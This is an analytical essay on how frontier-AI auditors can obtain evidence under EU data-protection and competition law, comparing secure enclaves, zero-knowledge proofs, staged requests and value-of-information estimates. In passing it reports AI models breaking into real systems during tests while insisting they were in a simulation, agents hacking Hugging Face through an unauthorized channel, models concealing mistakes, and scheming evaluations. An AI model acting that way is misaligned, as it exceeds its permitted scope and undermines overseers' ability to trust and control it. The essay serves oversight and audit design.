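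The bodies that might seek user conversations as evidence have different powers. American courts can order a company to produce evidence and punish anyone who misuses it. A private evaluator has only a contract with the company, and users are not parties to it. The European Commission can demand information, but the data minimization rule for EU institutions applies to any conversations it requests.

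### Anonymous to whom?

Removing identifying details matters more in EU law because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. The same data can be anonymous for one holder but not another, as with vehicle identification numbers. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, explains whose perspective counts in deciding whether data is anonymous.

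An auditor's independence affects whether the data it receives count as personal. If a company hires an agency to analyse data on its behalf, the EDPB judges identifiability from the company's perspective, so data the company can link to people are personal for the agency too. But if a hospital gives coded patient records to an institute that decides for itself how to study them, the EDPB uses the institute's perspective. The same conversations could therefore be personal data for a contractor following a developer's instructions but anonymous for an independent auditor.

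The CJEU has held that if data were personal for an organization when it collected them, it must inform people of the recipients of their data, even if those recipients cannot identify anyone. A developer that plans to share conversations with independent auditors should therefore tell its users.

An auditor's promise not to identify anyone is not enough to make the data anonymous. The EDPB distinguishes such a promise from a legal prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract, and says the promise should only supplement technical measures. It also says that a mixed dataset counts as personal data unless its holder handles the anonymous and personal parts separately. If 2,000 logs in a sample of 20 million still identified someone, the whole sample would normally fall under the GDPR.

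### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

Auditors may want training data to check whether a model was trained on their test questions or on dangerous material. The training text often contains personal data. It is less clear whether the weights do too, although they can sometimes reproduce passages of that text.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published by the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, argues that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records the relationships between them as numbers. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to a person. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü" but keeps no entry about her.

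The authority recognizes that researchers have extracted training text from some models, but says this takes considerable skill, may be illegal, and usually requires the original training data to confirm that the text is genuine. It therefore concludes that someone who obtains a copy of a model does not process personal data merely by storing it. The GDPR still applies to the training, users' prompts and the model's answers.

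Five months later, in December 2024, the EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, even by accident.

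The EDPB's approach is more convincing. Hamburg's argument about tokens is too broad, since it would also apply to an ordinary text file, whose individual letters do not identify anyone. The test should be whether someone can recover the information. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection authority, likewise says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

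Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger, but it applies less well to an auditor. A frontier auditor has technical skills and may receive both the weights and the training data, which the authority says most attackers lack. An auditor with permission to test for memorized text would also be acting legally. The same weights could therefore be anonymous for an ordinary user and personal data for the auditor.

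The EDPB's opinion makes a similar distinction between a public model, which anyone may attack, and an internal one that only employees can reach. It also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, since an output filter that stops users from obtaining personal data doesn't stop someone who has the weights. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

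A developer could cite the opinion as a reason not to share its weights, but it would then have to explain why it may store and run those weights itself. If it tells regulators that the model is anonymous, it cannot simply tell an auditor the opposite. It could still argue that an auditor who also had the training data could identify people more easily. It could address that concern by separating access to the weights from access to the training data, because an auditor testing the model's hacking skills rarely needs to search the training text for people's names.

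### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), explains that the Commission wanted to exclude pseudonymized data from the law's scope, which would have made it easier for companies to train AI on that data. The amendment could also have helped companies share pseudonymized conversations with auditors.

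The EU's member states rejected that change in their common position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Europe's privacy regulators had opposed the Commission's version, which the European Data Protection Supervisor said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

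The member states supported making it easier to use personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI", with almost no limits. Auditing a model might also count as processing in that context. Even then, an auditor would have a legal ground for processing conversations but no right to obtain them, and would still have to show that it needed them.

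The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate the final text with the member states.

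## Methods for answering audit questions with less disclosure

An auditor who is entitled to evidence may not need a copy of it. A developer can run the auditor's test on its own servers, or prove a fact about its training data without showing anyone the data. Under the GDPR's necessity test, every method that works makes it harder to justify a request for the evidence itself. Some of these methods are routine in other industries, but others have only worked on models far smaller than frontier models.

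### Running the auditor's tools on the developer's servers

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and the auditor works through a research interface. The auditor sends a program, such as one that records the model's activations for 1,000 prompts and checks them for signs of deception. The developer's servers run the program and return the result. Structured access is the usual way to provide de facto white-box access.

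To write a test that will run on a developer's model and data, the auditor needs to know how they are laid out. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and dataset, develops the test on those, and then submits it to run on the real ones. The auditor learns the result but does not receive the real weights or data. The developer, however, can see the whole test.

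The main drawback is the engineering time it requires from the developer. OpenAI offered a narrow version of this service when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving the weights. But Casper and colleagues say researchers are still working out how to make an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. Because some results could help an auditor reconstruct the weights, they suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone rule on the objection.

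The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. A developer that wanted a good result could run it on a safer version, and the auditor might not notice.

### On-site review

An auditor who works at the developer's offices can explore more freely than through an interface and can ask the engineers questions. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The embedded assessments at OpenAI work similarly.

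Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use for such visits, including accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents, escorts, and records of which files each visitor opened. Under the principle of least privilege, an account gives access only to what its holder's task requires. For example, an auditor checking how the company handles reports of misuse could read those reports but not the training code.

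These controls take staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up. The company must also trust the auditors, who can remember what they read. Confidentiality agreements help, but Casper and colleagues are unsure that, without new laws, companies could enforce them as effectively against outsiders as against employees. Auditors worry that activity logs can show the developer what they suspect. This is one reason the European Commission may order a provider to disable the logs.

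Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access for private evaluators adds to various security risks. Their paper does not cover regulators. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Queries are among the least dangerous, but still rate high for helping someone bypass the model's safeguards. The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, draw on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts. They do not measure how often audits cause leaks.

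One proposal makes developers responsible for technical protections, such as accounts that expire automatically, and makes both developers and evaluators responsible for contractual ones, such as a duty to destroy data. It also includes a checklist for the end of each evaluation, because an attacker could use an account left open by mistake.

### How a secure enclave works

With a research interface or an on-site visit, the developer can usually see the auditor's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. Auditors have good reason to keep their questions secret, because a model trained on them can get a misleading score. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that evaluation questions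 had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Outsiders can check the signed hash to confirm which program will handle their data before they send any, a process called attestation.

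In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the auditor use the same enclave:

1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. Each party uploads its code and its secret material in encrypted form.
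5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. A party may black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

### Three trials of enclaves

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for this purpose, ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot as a small-scale test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues then built a prototype at the University of Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. Its partners included AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks.

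| | 2024 pilot | 2025 prototype | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, from 2019 | Llama 3.1 8B, in compressed form | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Were the weights secret? | No | No | Yes |
| Test material | 5 rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and, separately, Singapore's AI safety institute |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud |

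In 2024, the participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it while on a call together. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. If there had been real secrets to protect, the arrangement would not have kept them all hidden, because the outside researcher could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see the evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

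The Cambridge prototype also deals with the risk that a developer submits one model for the audit and releases another. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When a member of the public later uses the model, another enclave runs it only if its hash matches the record. The user gets evidence that the answer came from the audited model without seeing its weights.

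The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU without an enclave. At that speed, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 19 days on one machine instead of about four hours, though renting more machines would shorten the wait. They would cost about $174 instead of $3.60, which is still little for an audit. The enclave only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from the lack of a GPU.

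Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model because of memory limits. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. An auditor who tests a compressed model for dangerous capabilities could therefore underestimate what the full model can do.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware. This would make the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since an attacker could steal them by breaking any one of the enclaves.

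### What the Google pilot achieved

The 2026 pilot was the first of these trials in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The MLCommons prompts, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither AVERI nor the Singapore institute could see the weights.

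AVERI still relied partly on Google's word, although Trask and colleagues describe the arrangement as a cryptographic guarantee. Google could not rewrite all of its code to use only functions from open-source libraries within the project, so AVERI agreed to let the enclave run some code that AVERI could not inspect and that could, in principle, have copied the prompts. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own service verified the attestation. The design protects users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but here the cloud provider was Google, the company under test.

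The pilot used a model much smaller than the largest ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Using many enclaves together also creates new ways to leak information. According to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model.

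Computation is less of an obstacle than it was for the Cambridge prototype, since NVIDIA says enclaves on its H100 GPUs add less than 5 per cent overhead. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The pilot was also a black-box test. To study a model's activations in an enclave, an auditor would need the developer to approve code that extracts information from them.

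### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to show that a secret model answered 90 of 100 questions correctly. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model or data, usually a hash, so that any later change can be detected.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, an audit system built on this principle. The developer commits to its training data, trains the model, and proves that each update to the weights followed correctly from the data. An auditor can then choose any calculation on the data or weights, and the developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof.

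With ZkAudit, the auditor learns only the answer to the audit question and the model's architecture. But the developer has to know the calculation to run it, so the auditor's method is not secret. Neither side needs to trust the other or a hardware manufacturer, but both rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. One version also requires that at least one of the more than 75 participants who generated the system's public parameters was honest.

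The difficulty is the work of producing the proofs. For one training step on one image, this took up to five and a half minutes, although checking the proof took only about a hundredth of a second. The trials used small models:

- A check for copyrighted images in a training set of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108.
- Testing whether a film recommender suppressed a particular title cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision.
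- Measuring how the recommender would have behaved under different conditions cost $8,456, because it required proofs of two training runs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07 per cent of the average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. This comparison is too favourable to the method, because the recommender was a small model trained on about 900,000 film ratings.

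Proofs of training are still far from practical for frontier models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot cover a model's whole training process without significant optimization. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, reports that researchers are only beginning to build prototypes.

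*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) makes the problem easier by leaving out the training data, so it cannot show what a model was trained on. It would let a developer prove that a particular language model reaches a stated result on data the auditor chooses. The prototype covers the main operations of a Transformer, the design behind most language models, which brings proofs of test results closer to practical use.

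### Redactions that a third party has checked

In checked redaction, which needs no special technology, the developer writes a full report, an outside reviewer reads it, and the public gets a version with some passages removed and the reviewer's opinion of the removals.

METR has used non-public evidence to review Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. METR (2026) judged the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. The review appeared on 12 March, about a month after the report's first version. For the earlier report on Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees. METR tries to indicate where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions they cannot check.

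Readers have to trust the reviewer, who has to trust that the full report is complete. A reviewer can object if the developer removes an embarrassing passage from the report, but not if the developer never included the information.

### Was pathogen data filtered out of the training set?

Suppose an auditor wants to check a developer's claim that it removed instructions for making viruses more dangerous from its training data, which contains 10 billion documents.

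An auditor with a copy of the whole dataset could search it in any way and might discover a category that the filter missed, such as papers in another language. But nearly all the documents would be irrelevant, and many would contain personal data. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high risk both for accidental exposure and for helping a rival reconstruct the developer's methods. Sharing the documents that the filter removed would be even more dangerous, since they would form a collection of harmful instructions. The auditor would also have to trust that the copy matched the dataset the developer had used.

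Reading documents at random would be hopeless if only one in a million were dangerous, as with rare failures in user conversations.

With controlled queries, the auditor could write a search on a mock dataset and have the developer run it on the real one. If a search for 500 technical terms found 40,000 documents out of 10 billion, an expert could read a random 300 of them, with any names removed, instead of receiving the whole dataset. If none of the 300 were dangerous, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the 40,000, or 400 documents, were. However, the search would miss dangerous documents that used none of the terms, and the developer could remove incriminating documents once it saw the terms. Running the search in an enclave could keep the terms secret, and the enclave could check the dataset against a hash published earlier to detect later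 removals.

For a zero-knowledge proof, the developer and the auditor would agree on a fixed filter, a program that labels each document as dangerous or safe. The developer would then commit to the dataset and prove that the filter found nothing dangerous in it, without showing the auditor any documents. The closest real trial is the copyright check on flower photographs, which cost about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking 10 billion documents would cost $1 billion, although a simple keyword filter might be much cheaper.

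The proof would also not show how well the filter worked. If the original data contained 10,000 dangerous documents and the filter caught 95 per cent of them, 500 would remain and the proof would still be valid. To show that it trained the model only on this dataset, the developer would also need a proof of training, which is not yet possible at this scale.

Controlled queries are the best of these options for most auditors, because an expert who notices something odd in the first 300 documents can change the search. A proof would be more useful if everyone already trusted the filter and the developer had to convince many parties that it had applied it. If the auditor mainly wants to know whether the model can help someone create a dangerous virus, testing and fine-tuning a helpful-only version would answer that more directly, without access to the training data.

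### Fixed questions and unnecessary data

Most of these methods work best when the auditor knows the question in advance. A zero-knowledge proof covers one specified calculation, and an enclave runs only the code that both sides have approved. If each new version of a test took 28 minutes to agree on and run, as in the 2024 pilot, an auditor would need about 23 hours to try 50 versions. On-site review works better for open-ended investigation, but the auditor sees more of the developer's secrets.

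Hiding information also does not show that the auditor needed it. An enclave could analyse 20 million user conversations when 10,000 would be enough to answer the question. Nobody would read the conversations, but the GDPR would still apply, so someone would have to justify including the other 19.99 million. A developer could also offer a valid proof of a trivial claim and refuse to answer the auditor's real question.

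Hurel and colleagues apply data minimization by asking evaluators to request only the access their evaluation requires, and developers to build environments from which it is hard to extract anything more. Their aim is "limiting the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". But they do not try to define how much access is sufficient.

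## Can an auditor know in advance what is necessary?

Asking auditors to request only the access they need assumes they can tell beforehand what they will need. If they can't, data minimization and frontier auditing appear to conflict:

1. Data minimization requires an auditor to link each item it requests to a stated purpose before seeing the item.
2. An auditor searching for failures that nobody has identified cannot make those links.
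3. A strict rule therefore blocks evidence whose relevance becomes clear only after someone has seen it.

The argument is valid, but the law requires less than its premises imply, and auditors usually know more about what they are looking for.

### Evidence whose relevance appeared late

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to its models through human feedback platforms where the company's classifiers were not running. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous exchanges. An auditor who asked only for flagged conversations, usually a sensible way to limit a request, would have received none from these platforms and missed the evidence in the raw transcripts.

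An investigator's question can also change. When Anthropic first reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After replaying the incidents and studying the models' activations, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. An auditor who wanted to learn how the test machines had reached the internet could have justified requesting network settings, but could hardly have justified requesting activations, which became relevant once someone doubted the models' explanations. Anthropic also admitted that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

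A narrow scope can leave out possible causes. In July, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, mostly examining the period from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, so the investigators could not easily find out whether these helped explain the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader: it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allows employees to share confidential information, and lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend.

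### The cement companies' questionnaire

Competition authorities also look for things they cannot describe in advance, since companies that fix prices try to leave no evidence. Companies that consider a request too speculative call it a "fishing expedition". The CJEU considered a very broad request in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), case C-247/14 P.

The European Commission suspected several cement producers of running a cartel. It inspected companies in 2008 and 2009, sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information, and opened formal proceedings in December 2010. In March 2011 it ordered the company to answer a 94-page questionnaire about its transactions in twelve countries over ten years. HeidelbergCement had twelve weeks to answer most of the questions. The Commission refused its request for 18 more weeks.

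The Commission said it was investigating market-sharing, price coordination, restrictions on trade and related practices in cement and related products. It gave only examples of the products. When opening the proceedings, it had named ten countries in particular, but the questionnaire also covered Denmark and Greece.

The CJEU annulled the request. It held that whether information is necessary depends on the purpose stated in the request. If the purpose is too vague, neither the company nor a court can check whether the information is necessary. The CJEU accepts less precise reasons for an inspection at the start of an investigation, when the authority does not yet know much. But the Commission sent this request more than two years after its first inspections, so it could have described its suspicions more precisely.

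The CJEU annulled the request because its explanation was inadequate, so it did not decide whether any of the questions were unnecessary. The phrase "fishing expedition" came not from the court but from Buzzi Unicem, another cement producer, which was challenging a 79-page questionnaire in a parallel case. Advocate General Wahl (2015), in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, advised the CJEU to reject the company's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, but agreed that the Commission's reasons were too vague. He added that if the Commission wanted a complete map of a company's revenue and costs without concrete signs of wrongdoing, it should use its separate power to conduct sector inquiries.

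By the time of the judgment, the Commission had closed the investigation without a decision because the evidence was "not sufficiently conclusive", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations*.

### Facebook's "big question"

Even a well-explained request can include a lot of irrelevant material. In a later case, from 2020, the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to produce internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook objected that the terms included everyday phrases such as "big question" and "for free", and called the request a fishing expedition.

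The General Court of the European Union disagreed in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The phrase "big question" came from an email instructing staff to deny certain operators access to Facebook's software interfaces, one of the practices under investigation. The Commission wanted to search for the phrase in only two people's documents from the period under investigation.

The General Court held that a request is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose" that the information may help it determine whether an infringement took place. The Commission does not have to be certain, or to give separate reasons for each search term. It took some of the terms from Facebook's reply to a request in March 2019, using one answer to design its next request.

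Meta appealed, and in February 2026 Advocate General Rantos advised the CJEU to dismiss the appeals, according to the court's press release, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). In his view, a request can meet the necessity test even if it produces many irrelevant documents. His opinion does not bind the court. The Commission had already added a protection under which it would examine documents containing sensitive personal data in a virtual data room.

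Under competition law, then, the authority must connect a category of evidence to a specific question, but it does not have to know what each document contains. The law therefore does not require the link described in the first premise. By the same reasoning, an auditor could request every transcript in which a model contacted an address outside its test network, without knowing which ones contained an attack.

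### How far competition law applies to AI audits

Article 91(4) of the EU AI Act, which sets out what a request for information must state, uses almost the same words as competition law. The CJEU would therefore probably expect similar precision from the European Commission. For example, a request to find out whether a model attacks systems outside its assigned task would be specific enough for a court to check.

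The analogy is weaker for evaluations of models. In competition law, the purpose of a request is to investigate a suspected infringement. Article 92 allows the European Commission to investigate systemic risks without suspecting the developer of breaking any rule. Such an investigation is more like a sector inquiry, and the Commission would have to describe a risk rather than an offence.

The tolerance for irrelevant documents may not fully carry over either. The General Court applied an ordinary necessity test and left the Commission considerable discretion, but the AI Act's confidentiality rule requires strict necessity, as did the CJEU for personal data in the Latvian tax case, C-175/20. A request for two executives' business emails is also much easier to defend than one for millions of users' conversations.

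Private evaluators work under contracts, so these cases do not bind them. But they too could write down what they want to find out and why the evidence might help.

Court review may also come too late, because a frontier model could be obsolete long before a court ruled on access to it. HeidelbergCement challenged the questionnaire in June 2011 and did not win until March 2016.

### Hypotheses and staged requests

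An auditor's purpose can be a hypothesis, such as "the model ignores evidence that its targets are real when that evidence would stop it finishing a task". The auditor can state this without knowing whether it is true or which transcripts contain the behaviour. This counts against the second premise, which assumes that an auditor must know what a failure looks like before searching for it.

An auditor will not anticipate every failure. Staged requests help with the unanticipated ones, because each answer can justify a more specific request. In the case of Anthropic's contractors, an auditor could first have asked for a table showing how many exchanges took place on each platform and how many the classifiers flagged, without any of the conversations. A count of zero flags in 133 million exchanges would be suspicious enough to justify asking for the classifier settings, which would show that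 the classifiers were off. The auditor could then ask Anthropic to run the classifiers on the stored transcripts and provide a sample of what they flagged. The auditor would reach the raw transcripts without having known about the gap at the start.

A small sample can also show how large the next one should be. Suppose an auditor reads 500 transcripts and finds that the model concealed a mistake in five of them, or 1 per cent. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need about 9,500 transcripts. The auditor could justify that number only after reading the first 500. If the auditor had found no concealed mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and whether that was low enough would depend on the harm such mistakes could cause.

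The requirement that data be adequate also counts against making the first sample too small to answer the auditor's question.

These replies show that data minimization does not have to block evidence whose relevance becomes clear only later, though it may still delay the auditor's access to that evidence.

### Delay and advance warning

Suppose an auditor has 20 working days before a model's release. If each of three requests takes four days to write, negotiate and fulfil, only eight days remain for everything else. An auditor given everything on the first day would have more time to investigate, but might spend much of it sorting through irrelevant material.

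The auditor and developer can avoid some of the delay by agreeing on the stages before the audit begins. For example, they could agree that if more than five of the first 500 transcripts show deception, the developer will open the full set the same day. This works less well for surprises, which no agreed rule covers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but adjust the scope as issues emerge. They would also make access proportional to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims to provide. They warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so a slow audit may describe a system that has since changed.

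Requesting data in stages can also warn the developer. A request for transcripts about one type of cyberattack reveals what the auditor suspects, and a dishonest developer could delete records or retrain the model before the next request. The European Commission may order a provider to disable logging of the Commission's own access, but it must still tell the provider the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of access it wants.

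The warning need not be very detailed. The CJEU held that the Commission must clearly indicate its suspicions but need not disclose everything it knows about them. Before explaining what it plans to examine, an auditor could also have the developer preserve the relevant records and publish a hash of the model, so that later changes to it are detectable. If those records include personal data, the extra storage of that data would need a justification.

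A long series of similar tests also gives the model more opportunities to recognize that it is being tested, even though it does not normally see the auditor's requests. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that failure rates may differ between models partly because the researchers did not find the setup most likely to make each model misbehave. An auditor therefore needs some freedom to vary its tests, which is hard to allow if each test must be approved separately.

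### What deeper access is worth

An auditor can estimate the value of evidence without knowing what it will show. Decision theorists call this the value of information and measure it by how much the evidence is expected to improve a decision. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 10 per cent of models are dangerous. A black-box test misses 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, while a test with deeper access misses 20 per cent. Both tests clear 95 per cent of safe models. An auditor who tested 1,000 models would get these results:

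| | Black-box test | Deeper test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Safe models cleared, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 60/915, or 6.6 per cent | 20/875, or 2.3 per cent |

Before any test, the chance that the auditor will wrongly clear a dangerous model is 6 per cent with the black-box test and 2 per cent with the deeper one. If that error causes a loss of 1,000 units, the deeper test reduces the average loss by 40 units per audit. Deeper access is therefore justified if the additional burden of disclosure, including the risk of leaks, the intrusion on people's privacy and the developer's time, is no more than 40 units.

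If p is the share of models that are dangerous, m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the black-box and deeper tests, and L is the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, then:

value of deeper access = p × (m₁ − m₂) × L

The result changes greatly with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Value of deeper access |
|---|---|
| None | 40 units |
| Only 1 per cent of models are dangerous | 4 units |
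| 30 per cent of models are dangerous | 120 units |
| The black-box test misses only 30 per cent | 10 units |
| The deeper test misses 50 per cent | 10 units |
| Wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs 10,000 units | 400 units |

False alarms cancel out in the original example because both tests produce the same number. If the deeper test cleared only 90 per cent of safe models, it would wrongly flag 45 more safe models for every 1,000 models tested. At 200 units per false alarm, that would reduce the value of deeper access from 40 units to 31. At 1,000 units per false alarm, the deeper test would do more harm than good, even if disclosure itself did no harm.

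### When a clean result should lead to more access

The example also shows a problem with allowing deeper access only after a suspicious result. The black-box test flags 40 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. Examining these 85 more closely could clear some of the safe models, but it would not catch the 60 dangerous models that passed the test.

Suppose instead that the auditor applies the deeper test to the 915 cleared models, and that this test catches every dangerous model the black-box test catches, plus 40 more. If we ignore any new false alarms, deeper access is worth about 44 units per cleared model, slightly more than the 40 units per model it was worth before the first test. A clean result from a weak test is therefore not a good reason to refuse further access. Staged requests should depend on how much risk remains, as well as on whether the auditor has found anything suspicious.

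### Comparing deeper access with the alternatives

Even if deeper access is worth 40 units, not every form of it is necessary. Suppose the auditor would miss 25 per cent of dangerous models if it fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers, and 20 per cent if it had a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning on the servers would be worth 35 units compared with the black-box test, so a copy would add only 5. If handing over a copy increased the disclosure cost by 25 units, the auditor should choose the servers.

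This comparison also limits arguments based on catastrophe. If a copy of the weights detected no more dangerous models than fine-tuning on the developer's servers, its extra value would be zero. That would hold even if an auditor put the loss from missing a dangerous model at a million units, which would raise the value of deeper access to 40,000 and could seem to justify almost anything. A leak of the weights might also contribute to a catastrophe, so the estimated harm from disclosure might have to rise too.

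The calculation does not replace the legal test. A court applying the GDPR asks whether less intrusive evidence would be enough, and does not simply add up harms in a common unit. The people harmed by disclosure may also differ from those who benefit from the audit. But writing down the estimates makes it easier to see what an auditor and a developer disagree about.

### Disagreements about the estimates

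Suppose disclosure would do 20 units of harm. The auditor believes the black-box test misses 60 per cent of dangerous models, so deeper access is worth 40 units and the request is justified. The developer believes the test misses only 25 per cent, so deeper access is worth 5 units and the request is excessive. They could agree about everything else, including the importance of privacy, and still reach opposite conclusions.

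METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. In its review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR in effect applied an informal value-of-information test. It judged the evidence "reasonably complete" because there were few areas where a little more information could have made a significant difference.

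Experiments can provide some of the estimates. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised an AI agent's success rate by 6.7 percentage points on the models that were easiest to audit. If the two tests in the example differed by that much, deeper access would be worth 6.7 units. The experiments in which fine-tuning recovered biology knowledge that had supposedly been removed would support a much higher figure. Auditing games like the one run by Marks and colleagues can measure miss rates, but only for planted flaws.

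The share of models that are dangerous is harder to estimate, because there are few frontier models, they differ from one another, and a dangerous one may not yet have caused visible harm. How bad it would be to wrongly clear a model depends partly on how people value lives, privacy and delayed benefits, which no experiment can settle.

Value judgements can also affect test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, discusses OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when testing what GPT-6 Astra could do. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability but more likely to credit the model with an ability it lacks. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but points out that it depends on which error one prefers. An auditor and a developer who prefer different errors could read the same transcripts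 and still disagree about whether the auditor needs more access, so it matters who supplies the estimates.

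## Who decides what an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor is testing an unreleased model for scheming and wants to record its activations to see whether the model can tell it is being tested. The developer offers an API that returns the model's answers and raw chain of thought, and considers this enough. The developer, the auditor, a regulator, a court or an independent arbiter could settle the dispute, and they might decide it differently.

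The invented numbers from the value-of-information example make the choice more precise. One in ten models is dangerous, the test with deeper access misses 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, and wrongly clearing one causes a loss of 1,000 units. Let m₁ be the share of dangerous models that the API test misses. If sharing the activations would do 20 units of harm, it is worthwhile when:

0.1 × (m₁ − 0.2) × 1,000 > 20, so m₁ > 0.4

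Whoever decides does not need the exact miss rate, only whether it is above 40 per cent.

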